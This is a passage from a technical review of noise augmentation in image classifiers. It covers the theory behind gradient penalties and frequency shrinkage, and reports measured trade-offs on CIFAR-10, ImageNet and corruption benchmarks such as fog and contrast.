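| 1 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 9.00 | 1.48 | 0 |

At the steepest point, the approximate penalty grows without limit as the output oscillates faster, while the true penalty levels off at 0.5 once the wavelength is much smaller than the noise level. At the peak, the gradient is zero, so the approximation gives no penalty, but noise moves the input to either side, where the output is lower, and this raises the true loss considerably.

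Rifai and colleagues point out that penalising the gradient at the training images guarantees flatness only in their immediate neighbourhood. In an extreme case, a function can have zero gradient at the tip of a spike and be almost infinitely steep right beside it. They show that a penalty on squared second derivatives appears in the expansion at order $\sigma^4$. Training with actual noise includes all of these higher terms because it evaluates the model away from the clean image. Grandvalet and colleagues found that the quality of the approximation depends on how smooth the network is overall.

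Commonly used noise levels are not obviously small in this sense. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at σ = 0.1 a noisy copy lies about 5.5 away from the original, a tenth of the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. Whether that is small depends on how sharply the network's output varies in the directions of the noise.

A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so a network of such units consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) points out that the second derivatives of such a classifier's scores are zero almost everywhere. This cannot replace Bishop's argument for dropping the second-derivative term, because all the curvature is in the kinks, and noise of realistic strength pushes the image across many of them. For a single unit whose input is exactly at the kink, normally distributed noise with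 standard deviation $s$ raises the average output from 0 to about $0.4s$. A derivative calculated on either side of the kink does not capture that change.

### Why white noise affects fine detail most

The gradient penalty has no built-in preference for any image frequency. Rewriting an image as a sum of waves, suitably scaled, preserves lengths, so $\|\nabla f\|^2$ is also the sum of the model's squared sensitivities to the individual waves. If $N_k$ is the noise power at image frequency $k$ and $g_k$ is the model's sensitivity to that wave, the penalty is

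$$\sum_k N_k\,|g_k|^2$$

White noise has the same power $\sigma^2$ at every frequency, so it penalises a given sensitivity equally at all of them. Noise with an uneven spectrum penalises sensitivity most at the frequencies where the noise is strongest. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) derives a direction-dependent penalty of this kind for a decoder of brain signals, where the added noise imitates natural artefacts. The same formula applies when a program adds one noise pattern to all three colour channels, as the Albumentations library does by default. This noise never changes the differences between the channels, so it doesn't penalise sensitivity to those differences.

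White noise makes a model rely less on fine detail because that detail is faint. The model needs a large weight on faint detail for it to affect the output, and the noise passes through the same large weight. Broad shapes have plenty of power, so a small weight is enough and lets through less noise.

A linear model makes this precise. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of waves, $\sum_k w_k x_k$. The waves vary independently around zero with power $S_k$, and without noise the best weights would be $\beta_k$. Up to a constant, the average loss with noise is

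$$\sum_k\Big[S_k(w_k-\beta_k)^2+\sigma^2 w_k^2\Big]$$

The first term is the error from using the wrong weight, and the second is the variance that the noise adds to the output. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_k$ to zero gives

$$w_k=\beta_k\,\frac{S_k}{S_k+\sigma^2}$$

Now suppose power falls with frequency as it does in photographs, with $S=1/f^2$ in units where $S=1$ at $f=1$, and set $\sigma^2=0.01$. The last column shows how much of the wave's useful contribution the model loses on clean images, measured as the increase in squared error divided by $S\beta^2$.

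| Image frequency $f$ | Power $S$ | Remaining share of the weight | Loss on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.10 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 98% |

The weight falls to half where the image and the noise have equal power, at $f=1/\sigma$. Doubling the noise level from 0.1 to 0.2 moves this point from $f=10$ to $f=5$. Yin and colleagues instead drew a new noise level uniformly between 0 and a maximum each time. A linear model trained this way depends only on the average noise variance, which is a third of the maximum variance. With a maximum noise level of 0.1, the weight falls to half at about $f=17$.

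The last column also shows why noise training can reduce clean accuracy. The shrunken weights are ideal for noisy images, but on clean images they underuse detail that is reliable. How much accuracy is lost depends on how well the fine detail predicts the label. The shrinkage multiplies the weight the model would otherwise have used, so a very informative texture can keep a larger weight than an uninformative shape.

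For linear models with squared error, the result holds at any noise level, because a linear function has no second derivatives and the expansion therefore has no further terms. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) show in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* that training with fresh Gaussian noise is exactly equivalent to ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. This equivalence holds when averaging over all possible noise. They also found in experiments that noisy copies computed once in advance can behave quite differently from fresh noise.

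The shrinkage factor depends only on a wave's power, so a texture shared by thousands of images and the grain of a single photograph shrink equally if their waves have the same power. Ridge penalties do limit how closely a linear model fits errors in its labels, and Lin and colleagues count this among the benefits of noise. But a linear model is quite rigid, while the completely flexible model of kernel regression can fit every label despite the noise. Deep networks fall between the two, so theory alone does not determine how much noise limits their memorisation.

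### What carries over to deep networks

The argument about faint detail also applies to networks. A smooth network is approximately linear around any particular image, so using a faint wave still requires a steep response, which also amplifies noise. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) extends the calculation from linear models to a network with a fixed, random first layer and a trainable second layer. With an unlimited supply of noise samples, Gaussian input noise again acts as a ridge penalty, but how strongly it penalises each direction depends on the first layer, the activation function and the noise level. The analysis relies partly on a conjecture, though simulations agreed with its predictions.

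The exact factor $S/(S+\sigma^2)$ does not carry over to deep networks. It assumes that the waves vary independently, but the waves that make up a sharp edge line up with one another. A deep network can use such patterns to separate edges from noise, and can respond strongly to fine detail in a high-contrast region while ignoring it in a smooth one. Repeated patterns can also be easier to detect. The weave of a fabric recurs across an image, so its power is concentrated at a few frequencies, where it may be well above the noise even though a typical photograph has little power there. Noise-trained networks should therefore use less fine detail overall, but they are unlikely to match the table above at every frequency.

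Another limitation comes from the directions in which noise moves an image. Researchers often picture natural images as lying near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, for example by slightly turning a dog's head. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis point out that Gaussian noise is almost always nearly perpendicular to such a surface. It adds grain, so training with it mostly makes the model less sensitive to changes that don't occur between clean photographs. In their experiments on strongly curved shapes, models trained with noise that followed the surface generalised better than models trained with Gaussian noise. Those were simple three-dimensional shapes, such as a rolled-up sheet, whose surfaces are known exactly, unlike that of photographs.

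A flat response suits classification, where the right answer stays the same when the image gets a little noisier. *Noise & pattern* (2025) notes that a flat response doesn't suit a model that has to reproduce its input, because the output must change whenever the image does.

### Noise in the hidden layers

Some training methods also add noise inside the network. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, analysed networks with Gaussian noise on the input and on every layer except the last. For half the squared error, the main part of the average effect is a penalty

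$$R=\frac12\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,\|J_k\|_F^2$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the noise level in layer $k$. The Jacobian $J_k$ is the table of rates at which the outputs change with that layer's values, and $\|J_k\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of its entries. The $k=0$ term is Bishop's penalty for noise on the image.

Camuto and colleagues relate this penalty to the frequencies that make up the learned function. Differentiating a wave of frequency $\omega$ multiplies its height by $\omega$, so squaring the derivative weights each component by roughly $\omega^2$, although the exact formula also depends on how the training data are distributed. This agrees with the blurred-loss identity, since $\exp(-\sigma^2\omega^2/2)$ is close to $1-\sigma^2\omega^2/2$ when the noise is weak.

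The penalty falls most heavily on the layers near the output. Noise added to the input and to each hidden layer accumulates as it passes through the network, so the last layers amplify noise from the most sources. Adding noise only to the image doesn't put this extra penalty on later layers, because the noise has only one source.

To test the theory, Camuto and colleagues trained six-layer ReLU networks to fit a sum of ten sine waves. As predicted, networks trained with noise learned functions with weaker high-frequency components and had smaller weights in their later layers. The input was a single number, so this is evidence about the frequency of the learned function, not about fine detail in images. In a test on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, networks trained with the penalty $R$ had similar test losses throughout training to networks trained with noise. $R$ was larger than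 the terms it leaves out, but Camuto and colleagues checked this only at the start of training and over the first 100 steps.

In practice, the effect of noise also depends on where it is added. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, ran simulations on one regression problem and one classification problem. Input noise improved generalisation on both, while noise on the weights helped only with classification.

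### Impulse noise

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, compare the theory of Gaussian and impulse noise as background to experiments that alternate clean and noisy phases of training. For Gaussian noise they expand the loss itself and obtain

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(x+\varepsilon)]\approx L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

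where $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss, one per pixel value. They call this a curvature penalty and say that Gaussian noise produces no Jacobian regularisation. The distinction is misleading, because the curvature of the loss contains the gradient of the output. For squared error, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)=2\|\nabla f\|^2+2(f-y)\Delta f$, which reproduces the two terms of the small-noise approximation. Near the minimum, Bishop's squared-gradient penalty is what remains.

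Impulse noise works differently because it changes the average image. Let it replace a share $p$ of the pixels, half with black and half with white. A pixel of value $x_i$ then changes on average by $p(\tfrac12-x_i)$, towards mid-grey. This produces a first-order term that zero-mean noise lacks:

$$p\sum_i\big(\tfrac12-x_i\big)\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

Wiemann and colleagues call this term "Jacobian regularisation". The expression normally means adding a penalty on the size of the Jacobian, usually the sum of its squared entries, as in the earlier methods that *DREG* (2026) reviews. Such a penalty is never negative, and reducing it always makes the model less sensitive overall. The first-order term for impulse noise instead measures how the loss changes in one direction, towards an image with less contrast. It is negative if reducing the contrast lowers the loss, and reducing the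 term does not always make the model less sensitive overall.

Wiemann and colleagues justify the label by showing that the term cannot exceed a quantity proportional to the length of the loss gradient. This upper bound doesn't make the term a penalty on the gradient, because the term can still be zero or negative when the gradient is steep. In an image of two black pixels, $\tfrac12-x$ is 0.5 for both. If the loss has slopes of 10 and −10 in the two pixels, the sum is zero even though the bound is 10. If both slopes are −10, the bound is still 10 but the sum is −10, so the steep gradient lowers the average loss.

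The first-order term also shrinks as the model fits its labels. For squared error, the slope of the loss is $2(f-y)$ times the slope of the output, and $f-y$ is small near the minimum. Bishop's argument for dropping the second-derivative term under Gaussian noise therefore applies to the first-order term too.

Impulse noise produces a gradient penalty through the second-order term, which weights the curvature of the loss at each pixel by $\tfrac12-x_i+x_i^2$. This weight is ¼ for mid-grey and ½ for black or white. For squared error near the minimum, the penalty on the squared slope of the output therefore has a weight between $p/4$ and $p/2$ at each pixel. Replacing 5% of the pixels should have about the same effect as adding Gaussian noise with σ between 0.11 and 0.16, as far as this approximation holds.

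The approximation may not hold very far, because impulse noise is never small for the pixels it hits, and Wiemann and colleagues replaced up to 65% of the pixels. They also dropped the second-order terms involving two different pixels, arguing that these average to zero in large batches. But the average of such a product is $p^2(\tfrac12-x_i)(\tfrac12-x_j)$, which is zero only if one of the pixels is mid-grey on average, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. At $p=0.65$, $p^2$ is 0.42, so the dropped terms are not negligible.

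Impulse noise reduces the contrast by a fraction $p$ and adds independent zero-mean noise whose strength depends on the pixel's brightness. This added noise mostly affects fine detail, for the same reason Gaussian noise does. Wiemann and colleagues say the loss of local information causes a shift from fine detail to large-scale features. But the expansion contains nothing about image frequency, so it implies this shift only when combined with the facts that independent pixel noise has a flat spectrum and that photographs have little power at high frequencies.

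### Multiplicative noise

Multiplying a pixel of value $x_i$ by a random factor with mean one and standard deviation $\kappa$ is the same as adding zero-mean noise with standard deviation $\kappa x_i$. Camuto and colleagues use this equivalence to extend their results to multiplicative noise in hidden layers. The table shows the results of the small-noise approximation for all three types of noise, assuming squared error and a model that nearly fits its labels.

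| Noise, drawn separately for each pixel | Average change to a pixel of value $x$ | Weight on the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | none | $\sigma^2$ everywhere |
| Multiplicative | none | $\kappa^2x^2$: zero for black, $\kappa^2$ for white |
| Impulse | $p(\tfrac12-x)$, towards mid-grey | $p(\tfrac12-x+x^2)$: $p/4$ for mid-grey, $p/2$ for black or white |

Multiplicative noise therefore penalises a model for relying on fine differences in bright regions but not in dark ones. At mid-grey, multiplicative noise with $\kappa=0.2$ is as strong as Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$.

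Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, derive a result that does not depend on a Taylor expansion and so takes the kinks of ReLU units into account. They study networks with one hidden layer, squared error and normally distributed factors. The average noisy loss splits into three parts:

- **The loss of a smoothed network.** This network has the same weights, but a gradual transition replaces the kink in each unit. The transition widens as the noise gets stronger.
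- **A penalty that depends on the data.** It is approximately $\tfrac12\kappa^2\sum_i x_i^2(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$ for each image, where $f$ is the smoothed network. This matches the weight in the table, since Kolomyaki and colleagues use half the squared error.
- **A remainder**, for which they prove an upper limit.

The first two parts correspond to the two terms in the exact split of squared error: the error of the average output and the variance of the output. The bound on the remainder is tight when the inputs to the hidden units are far from the kinks compared with the noise. In the worst case the bound grows in proportion to $\kappa$, while the penalty grows as $\kappa^2$, so for weak noise and units close to their kinks the theorem allows a remainder larger than the penalty. In simulations, the average output of a ReLU unit closely matched the smoothed version for $\kappa$ up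 to about 0.2.

Kolomyaki and colleagues also prove that training under this noise converges, down to an error that depends on the noise level. The proof requires the number of hidden units to grow with the fourth power of the number of training examples, which is far more units than any practical network has. They also tested the method as a privacy defence, but the theorem does not cover how much a trained network memorises.

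These results all assume a separate factor for each pixel. If one factor multiplies the whole image, as in the default setting of Albumentations, the penalty becomes $\kappa^2(x\cdot\nabla f)^2$. The penalty then applies only to the model's response to overall brightness, so the model can remain as sensitive as before to fine detail that doesn't affect that response.

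## Measured changes in frequency sensitivity, and their cost at low frequencies

In the linear model, added noise makes a classifier rely much less on high image frequencies (fine detail) and barely changes its use of low ones (broad shapes). Noise training also made trained networks far less sensitive to high frequencies, but unlike in the linear model, it made them more sensitive to the lowest ones. Their accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images dropped sharply.

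### Making a Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues tested one image frequency at a time. Let $U_{i,j}$ be a pattern of stripes with a single frequency and direction, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to one. The altered version of a test image $X$ is

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $r$ is randomly +1 or −1, and the norm $v$ sets the strength of the stripes. The procedure has four steps:

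1. Pick one frequency, which corresponds to one cell of the chart.
2. Add its pattern to the test images at the chosen norm, treating the colour channels independently.
3. Record the model's error rate on the altered images as the colour of that cell.
4. Repeat for every other frequency.

The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the chart and the highest at the edges. Every pattern has the same norm, so differences between cells reflect the model's sensitivity, not the strength of the disturbance.

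Yin and colleagues used a norm of 4 on CIFAR-10, which for most frequencies changes pixel values by up to about 0.18 in either direction. On ImageNet they used a norm of 15.7, which changes pixel values by only up to about 0.10 because it is spread over 49 times as many pixels. Their ImageNet chart covers only the central 63 by 63 cells, or frequencies up to about 0.14 cycles per pixel, well below those of the finest detail in the images.

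Gaussian training noise spreads its energy over all the striped patterns, so even at the maximum training level it gives each one a typical norm of only 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. The heat-map test adds a single pattern at about forty times that norm, so it measures whether robustness to random noise carries over to strong, regular stripes.

### Heat maps of noise-trained networks

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of channels, and drew the noise level from the range 0 to 0.1. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with noise levels up to 0.4. They compared each with an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

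The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network made far fewer at high frequencies, so its robustness carried over to stripes. It was slightly but noticeably worse than the ordinary network at the lowest frequencies. The ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

A second test showed the low-frequency loss more clearly. Yin and colleagues generated Gaussian noise, kept only a chosen band of frequencies, and rescaled the result to a norm of 8 before adding it to CIFAR-10 images. The narrowest low-frequency band, of bandwidth 3, contains nine of the 1,024 frequency cells, which represent the average brightness and the waves that complete at most one cycle across the image in either direction. With noise in this band, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one, but the noise-trained network did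 much better when the noise was confined to high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues attribute the loss to a greater reliance on low-frequency information. The linear shrinkage formula cannot produce this effect, because it assumes that the waves vary independently, and under that assumption noise never increases a weight. In photographs, however, shape and texture often indicate the same label. Suppose that a label $y$ has variance 1, and that a model can predict it from a strong shape signal and a faint texture signal:

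$$x_1=y+e_1,\qquad x_2=0.1\,(y+e_2)$$

The errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and have variance 0.1. On clean images, the best linear prediction gives the shape a weight of 0.48 and the texture a weight of 4.8. After adding noise with σ = 0.1 to both signals, the best weight for each is 0.83. The noise makes the texture less reliable, so the best prediction relies more on the shape. The same distortion of the shape now changes the output about 1.7 times as much as before.

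### Gains and losses on common corruptions

Ford and colleagues had noticed that noise training helps with some common corruptions and hurts with others, and Yin and colleagues investigated whether frequency explains the difference. The table gives their networks' accuracy in per cent, averaged over each corruption's five severities.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, noise-trained |
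|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | 36.6 | 36.5 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 86.0 | 84.3 | 56.4 | 60.0 |
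| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

Noise training greatly improved accuracy on noisy images and considerably improved it under several distortions that damage fine detail. But it reduced accuracy under fog by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, and under contrast changes by 25 and 9 points respectively. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two points on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.1% under Gaussian blur but fell from 80.8% to 77.2% under motion blur.

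The benefit was mostly limited to noise corruptions. On CIFAR-10, mean accuracy over all 15 corruptions rose from 77.3% to 82.9%, but nearly nine tenths of that gain came from the three kinds of noise. The average gain over the other twelve was only 0.8 points. On ImageNet, where Yin and colleagues tested 12 of the 15 corruptions, the average gain outside the noise group was 0.3 points.

The mean corruption error (mCE) on CIFAR-10 fell only from 100 to 98. Yin and colleagues calculated it relative to the ordinary network instead of AlexNet, which gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handled well. The ordinary network's error under fog was only 10%, so the noise-trained network's 28% counts as nearly triple.

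To relate these changes to frequency, Yin and colleagues measured how much of each corruption's energy lies at high frequencies. If $C(X)$ is the corrupted image and $H$ is a filter that keeps the 729 highest-frequency cells of the 1,024, the share is

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

Noise training tended to improve performance more on corruptions with a larger high-frequency share, and to reduce it on those with a small share, such as fog and contrast.

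This pattern is real, but reliance on low frequencies probably doesn't explain all of the losses. The CIFAR-10 network with a low-pass filter in front of it could not use high frequencies, but it still scored 10 points higher than the noise-trained network under fog and 12 points higher under contrast changes. Something other than the loss of fine detail must have hurt the noise-trained network.

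One plausible cause is that noise training teaches a network to ignore faint variation. Lowering the contrast makes every part of an image fainter, so such a network may ignore the object as well. The ImageNet results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. The low-pass network did about as badly as the noise-trained one on contrast (34.7%) and worse on fog (40.3%), but its filter was much harsher and removed 96% of the frequency cells.

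### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency content alone determined which corruptions a model can handle, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with what they call fog noise, a random mixture of all the striped patterns:

$$\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad \varepsilon_{i,j}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

They chose each $\sigma_{i,j}$ to match the typical strength of that pattern in the benchmark's fog. The network trained on this noise did become more robust to low-frequency stripes, as its heat map showed. On actual fog, however, it was worse than the ordinary network at every severity (accuracy in per cent):

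| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

At the highest severity, accuracy fell by 28 points. A heat map can therefore improve in the region where a corruption has most of its energy even though accuracy on that corruption gets much worse.

A power spectrum measures the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up with one another or with the image. Turning a single black pixel white in a 32 by 32 image adds equal power at every frequency. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.03 has almost the same expected spectrum, but it covers the whole image in faint grain. A model could easily be robust to one of these changes but not the other.

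Contrast changes show why a change's relation to the image matters. Reducing the contrast by half subtracts half of each pixel's difference from the average brightness, while increasing it by half adds the same amount. The two changes have identical spectra, because squaring removes the sign, but the first makes the object fainter and the second makes it stand out. Their spectrum is a scaled copy of the image's own. Contrast reduction therefore weakens every frequency by the same proportion, and it counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

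The benchmark's fog also reduces the contrast of whatever is behind it, because it adds a bright, cloud-like pattern and then rescales the image. Fog noise is drawn independently of the image and is as likely to darken a region as to brighten it. Training on fog noise therefore rewards a model for ignoring broad light and dark areas, but does not train it to recognise objects with reduced contrast.

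Yin and colleagues suggest a further reason: low frequencies carry most of the content of a photograph. A model loses little by learning to ignore high frequencies, but it would lose much of the object if it ignored low ones.

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, showed that altering contrast, a different low-frequency change, does help. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on 100 ImageNet classes with a varied mixture of image transformations, and trained it further on images with altered contrast. Accuracy improved under fog, frost and brightness changes, and the error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. They argue that random low-frequency noise fails because it destroys the statistics of natural images. An image with altered contrast keeps its structure and resembles a foggy photograph.

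When Saikia and colleagues instead trained the same network further on Gaussian noise and blur, its error on clean images rose to 13.2% and it performed worse on low-frequency corruptions. This agrees with the trade-off Yin and colleagues found, although the experiment does not separate the effects of noise and blur.

### Later measurements on convolutional networks

The losses on fog and contrast have reappeared in later work on convolutional networks, but the shift towards low frequencies looks smaller when researchers measure it differently. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and took its Fourier transform. If $G(u,v)$ is the result, the sensitivity at distance $k$ from the lowest frequency is the share of the gradient's power in that ring:

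$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|G(u,v)|^2}$$

$r(u,v)$ is the distance of a cell from the centre of the chart, rounded to a whole number. The shares are averages over 1,000 validation images. Training a ResNet-50 with noise at σ = 0.1 shifted its sensitivity only slightly towards low frequencies on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

This is consistent with the large improvements in the heat maps. The shares always add up to one, so a network that became half as sensitive at every frequency would have the same shares. The gradient also describes the response to tiny changes, while the heat maps use strong stripes. Gradient shares are better for comparing the balance between frequencies, and heat maps for measuring how many errors a given disturbance causes.

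Krishnamachari and colleagues also trained networks on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on corruptions of severity 2. Noise training lowered accuracy from 44.6% to 35.0% under fog and from 40.9% to 27.1% under contrast changes, but barely changed clean accuracy. Accuracy also fell under all four kinds of blur, with the largest drop, from 59.2% to 38.8%, under defocus blur. Yin and colleagues had found small or moderate gains on ImageNet under defocus and glass blur, so noise training does not reliably protect against blur.

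A simple preference for low frequencies does not fit these results. When Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all but the lowest frequencies from the 25-class test images, the noise-trained network scored 36.7% and the ordinary network scored 54.2%. But on CIFAR-10, noise training improved accuracy on filtered images, from 78.1% to 84.4% with the mildest filter. Perhaps the network trained on larger images learned to depend on sharp edges that stand out from the noise, which both blurring and filtering remove.

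Another of their tests suggests that noise training does little to make a classifier use an object's overall arrangement. They cut CIFAR-10 images into four squares and shuffled them, which destroys the arrangement but keeps the local detail. The ordinary network classified 66.5% of the shuffled images correctly and the noise-trained one 62.9%. A network trained on adversarial perturbations scored 45.2%, which suggests it depended much more on the arrangement.

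Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, confirmed the high-frequency benefit with a test that adds noise to one frequency band at a time. They trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, adding noise with σ = 0.1 to half of the images. Under noise centred on 0.475 cycles per pixel, close to the highest possible frequency, it scored 58.2%, compared with 44.3% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean images was slightly higher, at 74.4% compared with 73.9%, but the two networks differed in learning rate and other training settings, so the noise may not be the cause.

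Their study is mainly about what image models can learn from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness, and it uses the noise-trained network as a comparison. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, noise training raised the share of decisions that followed the shape from 21% to only 26%. Humans followed the shape 96% of the time on the same test, so lower sensitivity to high-frequency noise does not imply a human-like preference for shape.

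Results from different band-by-band tests are not directly comparable. Kihara and colleagues found that the measured drops in accuracy became roughly a hundred times smaller when they halved the strength of their noise and selected frequencies with a circular ring instead of a square one. A result from such a test means little unless an ordinary network is measured in exactly the same way.

### Transformers and large pretrained models

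It is unclear whether the trade-off extends to transformers. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision transformer with DINOv2, a method that learns from images without labels. In one version, they applied Gaussian noise only to a randomly chosen square of each image. They froze each network, trained a simple classifier on top of it, and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes (accuracy in per cent).

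| Test images | Without noise | With noise in patches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 21.7 | 48.7 |
| Impulse noise | 17.3 | 44.9 |
| Defocus blur | 33.8 | 32.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 37.2 | 35.4 |
| Frost | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Fog | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| Contrast | 45.8 | 47.8 |

Accuracy under noise rose as much as in convolutional networks. Accuracy under fog and contrast changes also rose, by about two points, which is the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found at low frequencies. It fell slightly under some kinds of blur. The architecture may not be the reason for the difference from Yin and colleagues, because the clean part of each image let the network continue to train on faint detail, and learning without labels may also have changed the effect of the noise. Separating these factors would require comparing convolutional networks and transformers trained on the same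 whole-image noise. The description of the noise is also ambiguous. In one passage the noise replaces the patch, while in another it alters the existing pixels with values centred on one.

Zhang and colleagues also made a Fourier heat map for their full training method, which combines noisy patches with a long initial phase on low-resolution images. The resulting model had lower error than standard DINOv2 over much of the map, including the low-frequency centre, but higher error in a band between the middle and high frequencies. The map cannot show how much of either change came from the noise.

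Studies of larger pretrained models have measured frequency sensitivity but have not compared versions trained with and without added noise. Nie and colleagues found CLIP most sensitive at middle and high frequencies, which suggests that noise training might help there. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a method that needs no access to a model's internals. It shows a model faint noise from a single frequency band, asks whether the image contains a pattern, and finds the contrast at which the model answers yes half the time. The two InternVL3 models were most vulnerable to noise in bands below the highest frequencies, so white noise may not target their weakest bands. The answers also depended on how the question was worded, so a comparison of models before and after noise training would need to average over many wordings, as the study did with 25.

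Noise training is a particular concern for tasks that depend on texture, because it could strengthen the low-frequency shortcuts that networks already use in those tasks. Even in networks trained without noise, Şirin and colleagues measured accuracy drops of up to 70% under the mildest fog, which disrupts those shortcuts.

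## Choosing the type, strength, placement and timing of the noise

Noise training lowers a model's accuracy on clean, foggy and low-contrast images by an amount that depends heavily on how the noise is applied. The drop is smallest in recipes that also train the model on clean images or clean parts of images.

### Transfer between kinds of noise

Uniform noise shifts each pixel by an amount drawn evenly from a fixed range, and to people it looks much like impulse noise. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that training networks on either type gave almost no protection against the other. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "car", and trained networks based on ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted versions. A network trained on impulse noise scored well above chance (6.25%) on new images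 with impulse noise, but close to chance on images with uniform noise.

Training on other distortions hardly helped networks handle a type of noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight kinds of image each, including one of two types of noise and leaving out the other. These networks scored 11% to 14% on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network that had trained on it.

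The test was unusually hard, though. Geirhos and colleagues always converted images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, so a network trained only on impulse noise was tested on faint, colourless pictures as well as unfamiliar noise. These changes can't fully explain the result, because the network whose training left out only uniform noise had seen both low-contrast images and impulse noise, though never in the same image. The noise was also very heavy, with four of the eight impulse-noise settings replacing at least half of the pixels.

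Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, attribute the failure partly to that severity. They got much better transfer by taking a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and training it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch. They also tried speckle noise, which is multiplicative. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C in per cent. "Varied" means that they picked the noise level at random from five values between 0.08 and 0.38.

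| Test images | Ordinary | Speckle | Gaussian, varied | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 55 | 67 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 49 | 64 | 57 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 43 | 43 | 47 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 32 | 33 | 38 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 49 | 50 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 58 | 60 | 62 |
| Frost | 38 | 41 | 42 | 44 |
| Fog | 46 | 46 | 45 | 44 |
| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
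| All 12 non-noise corruptions | 42 | 45 | 45 | 47 |

Protection can transfer between kinds of noise. Training with speckle noise doubled accuracy under impulse noise, and training with Gaussian noise more than doubled it. The evidence for transfer from impulse noise to Gaussian noise is weaker. When Wiemann and colleagues trained a vision transformer further with occasional impulse noise, its error under Gaussian noise fell from 80.2% to 76.7%.

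The gains also went beyond noise. With σ = 0.5, average accuracy on the twelve other corruptions rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while clean accuracy slipped from 76.1% to 75.9%. Yin and colleagues had found almost no average gain outside the noise group on ImageNet, and large losses under fog and contrast changes. Here fog cost about two points and contrast nothing. (Rusak and colleagues used the released benchmark files, whose extra JPEG compression lowers scores, so the changes are more comparable between the studies than the accuracies themselves.)

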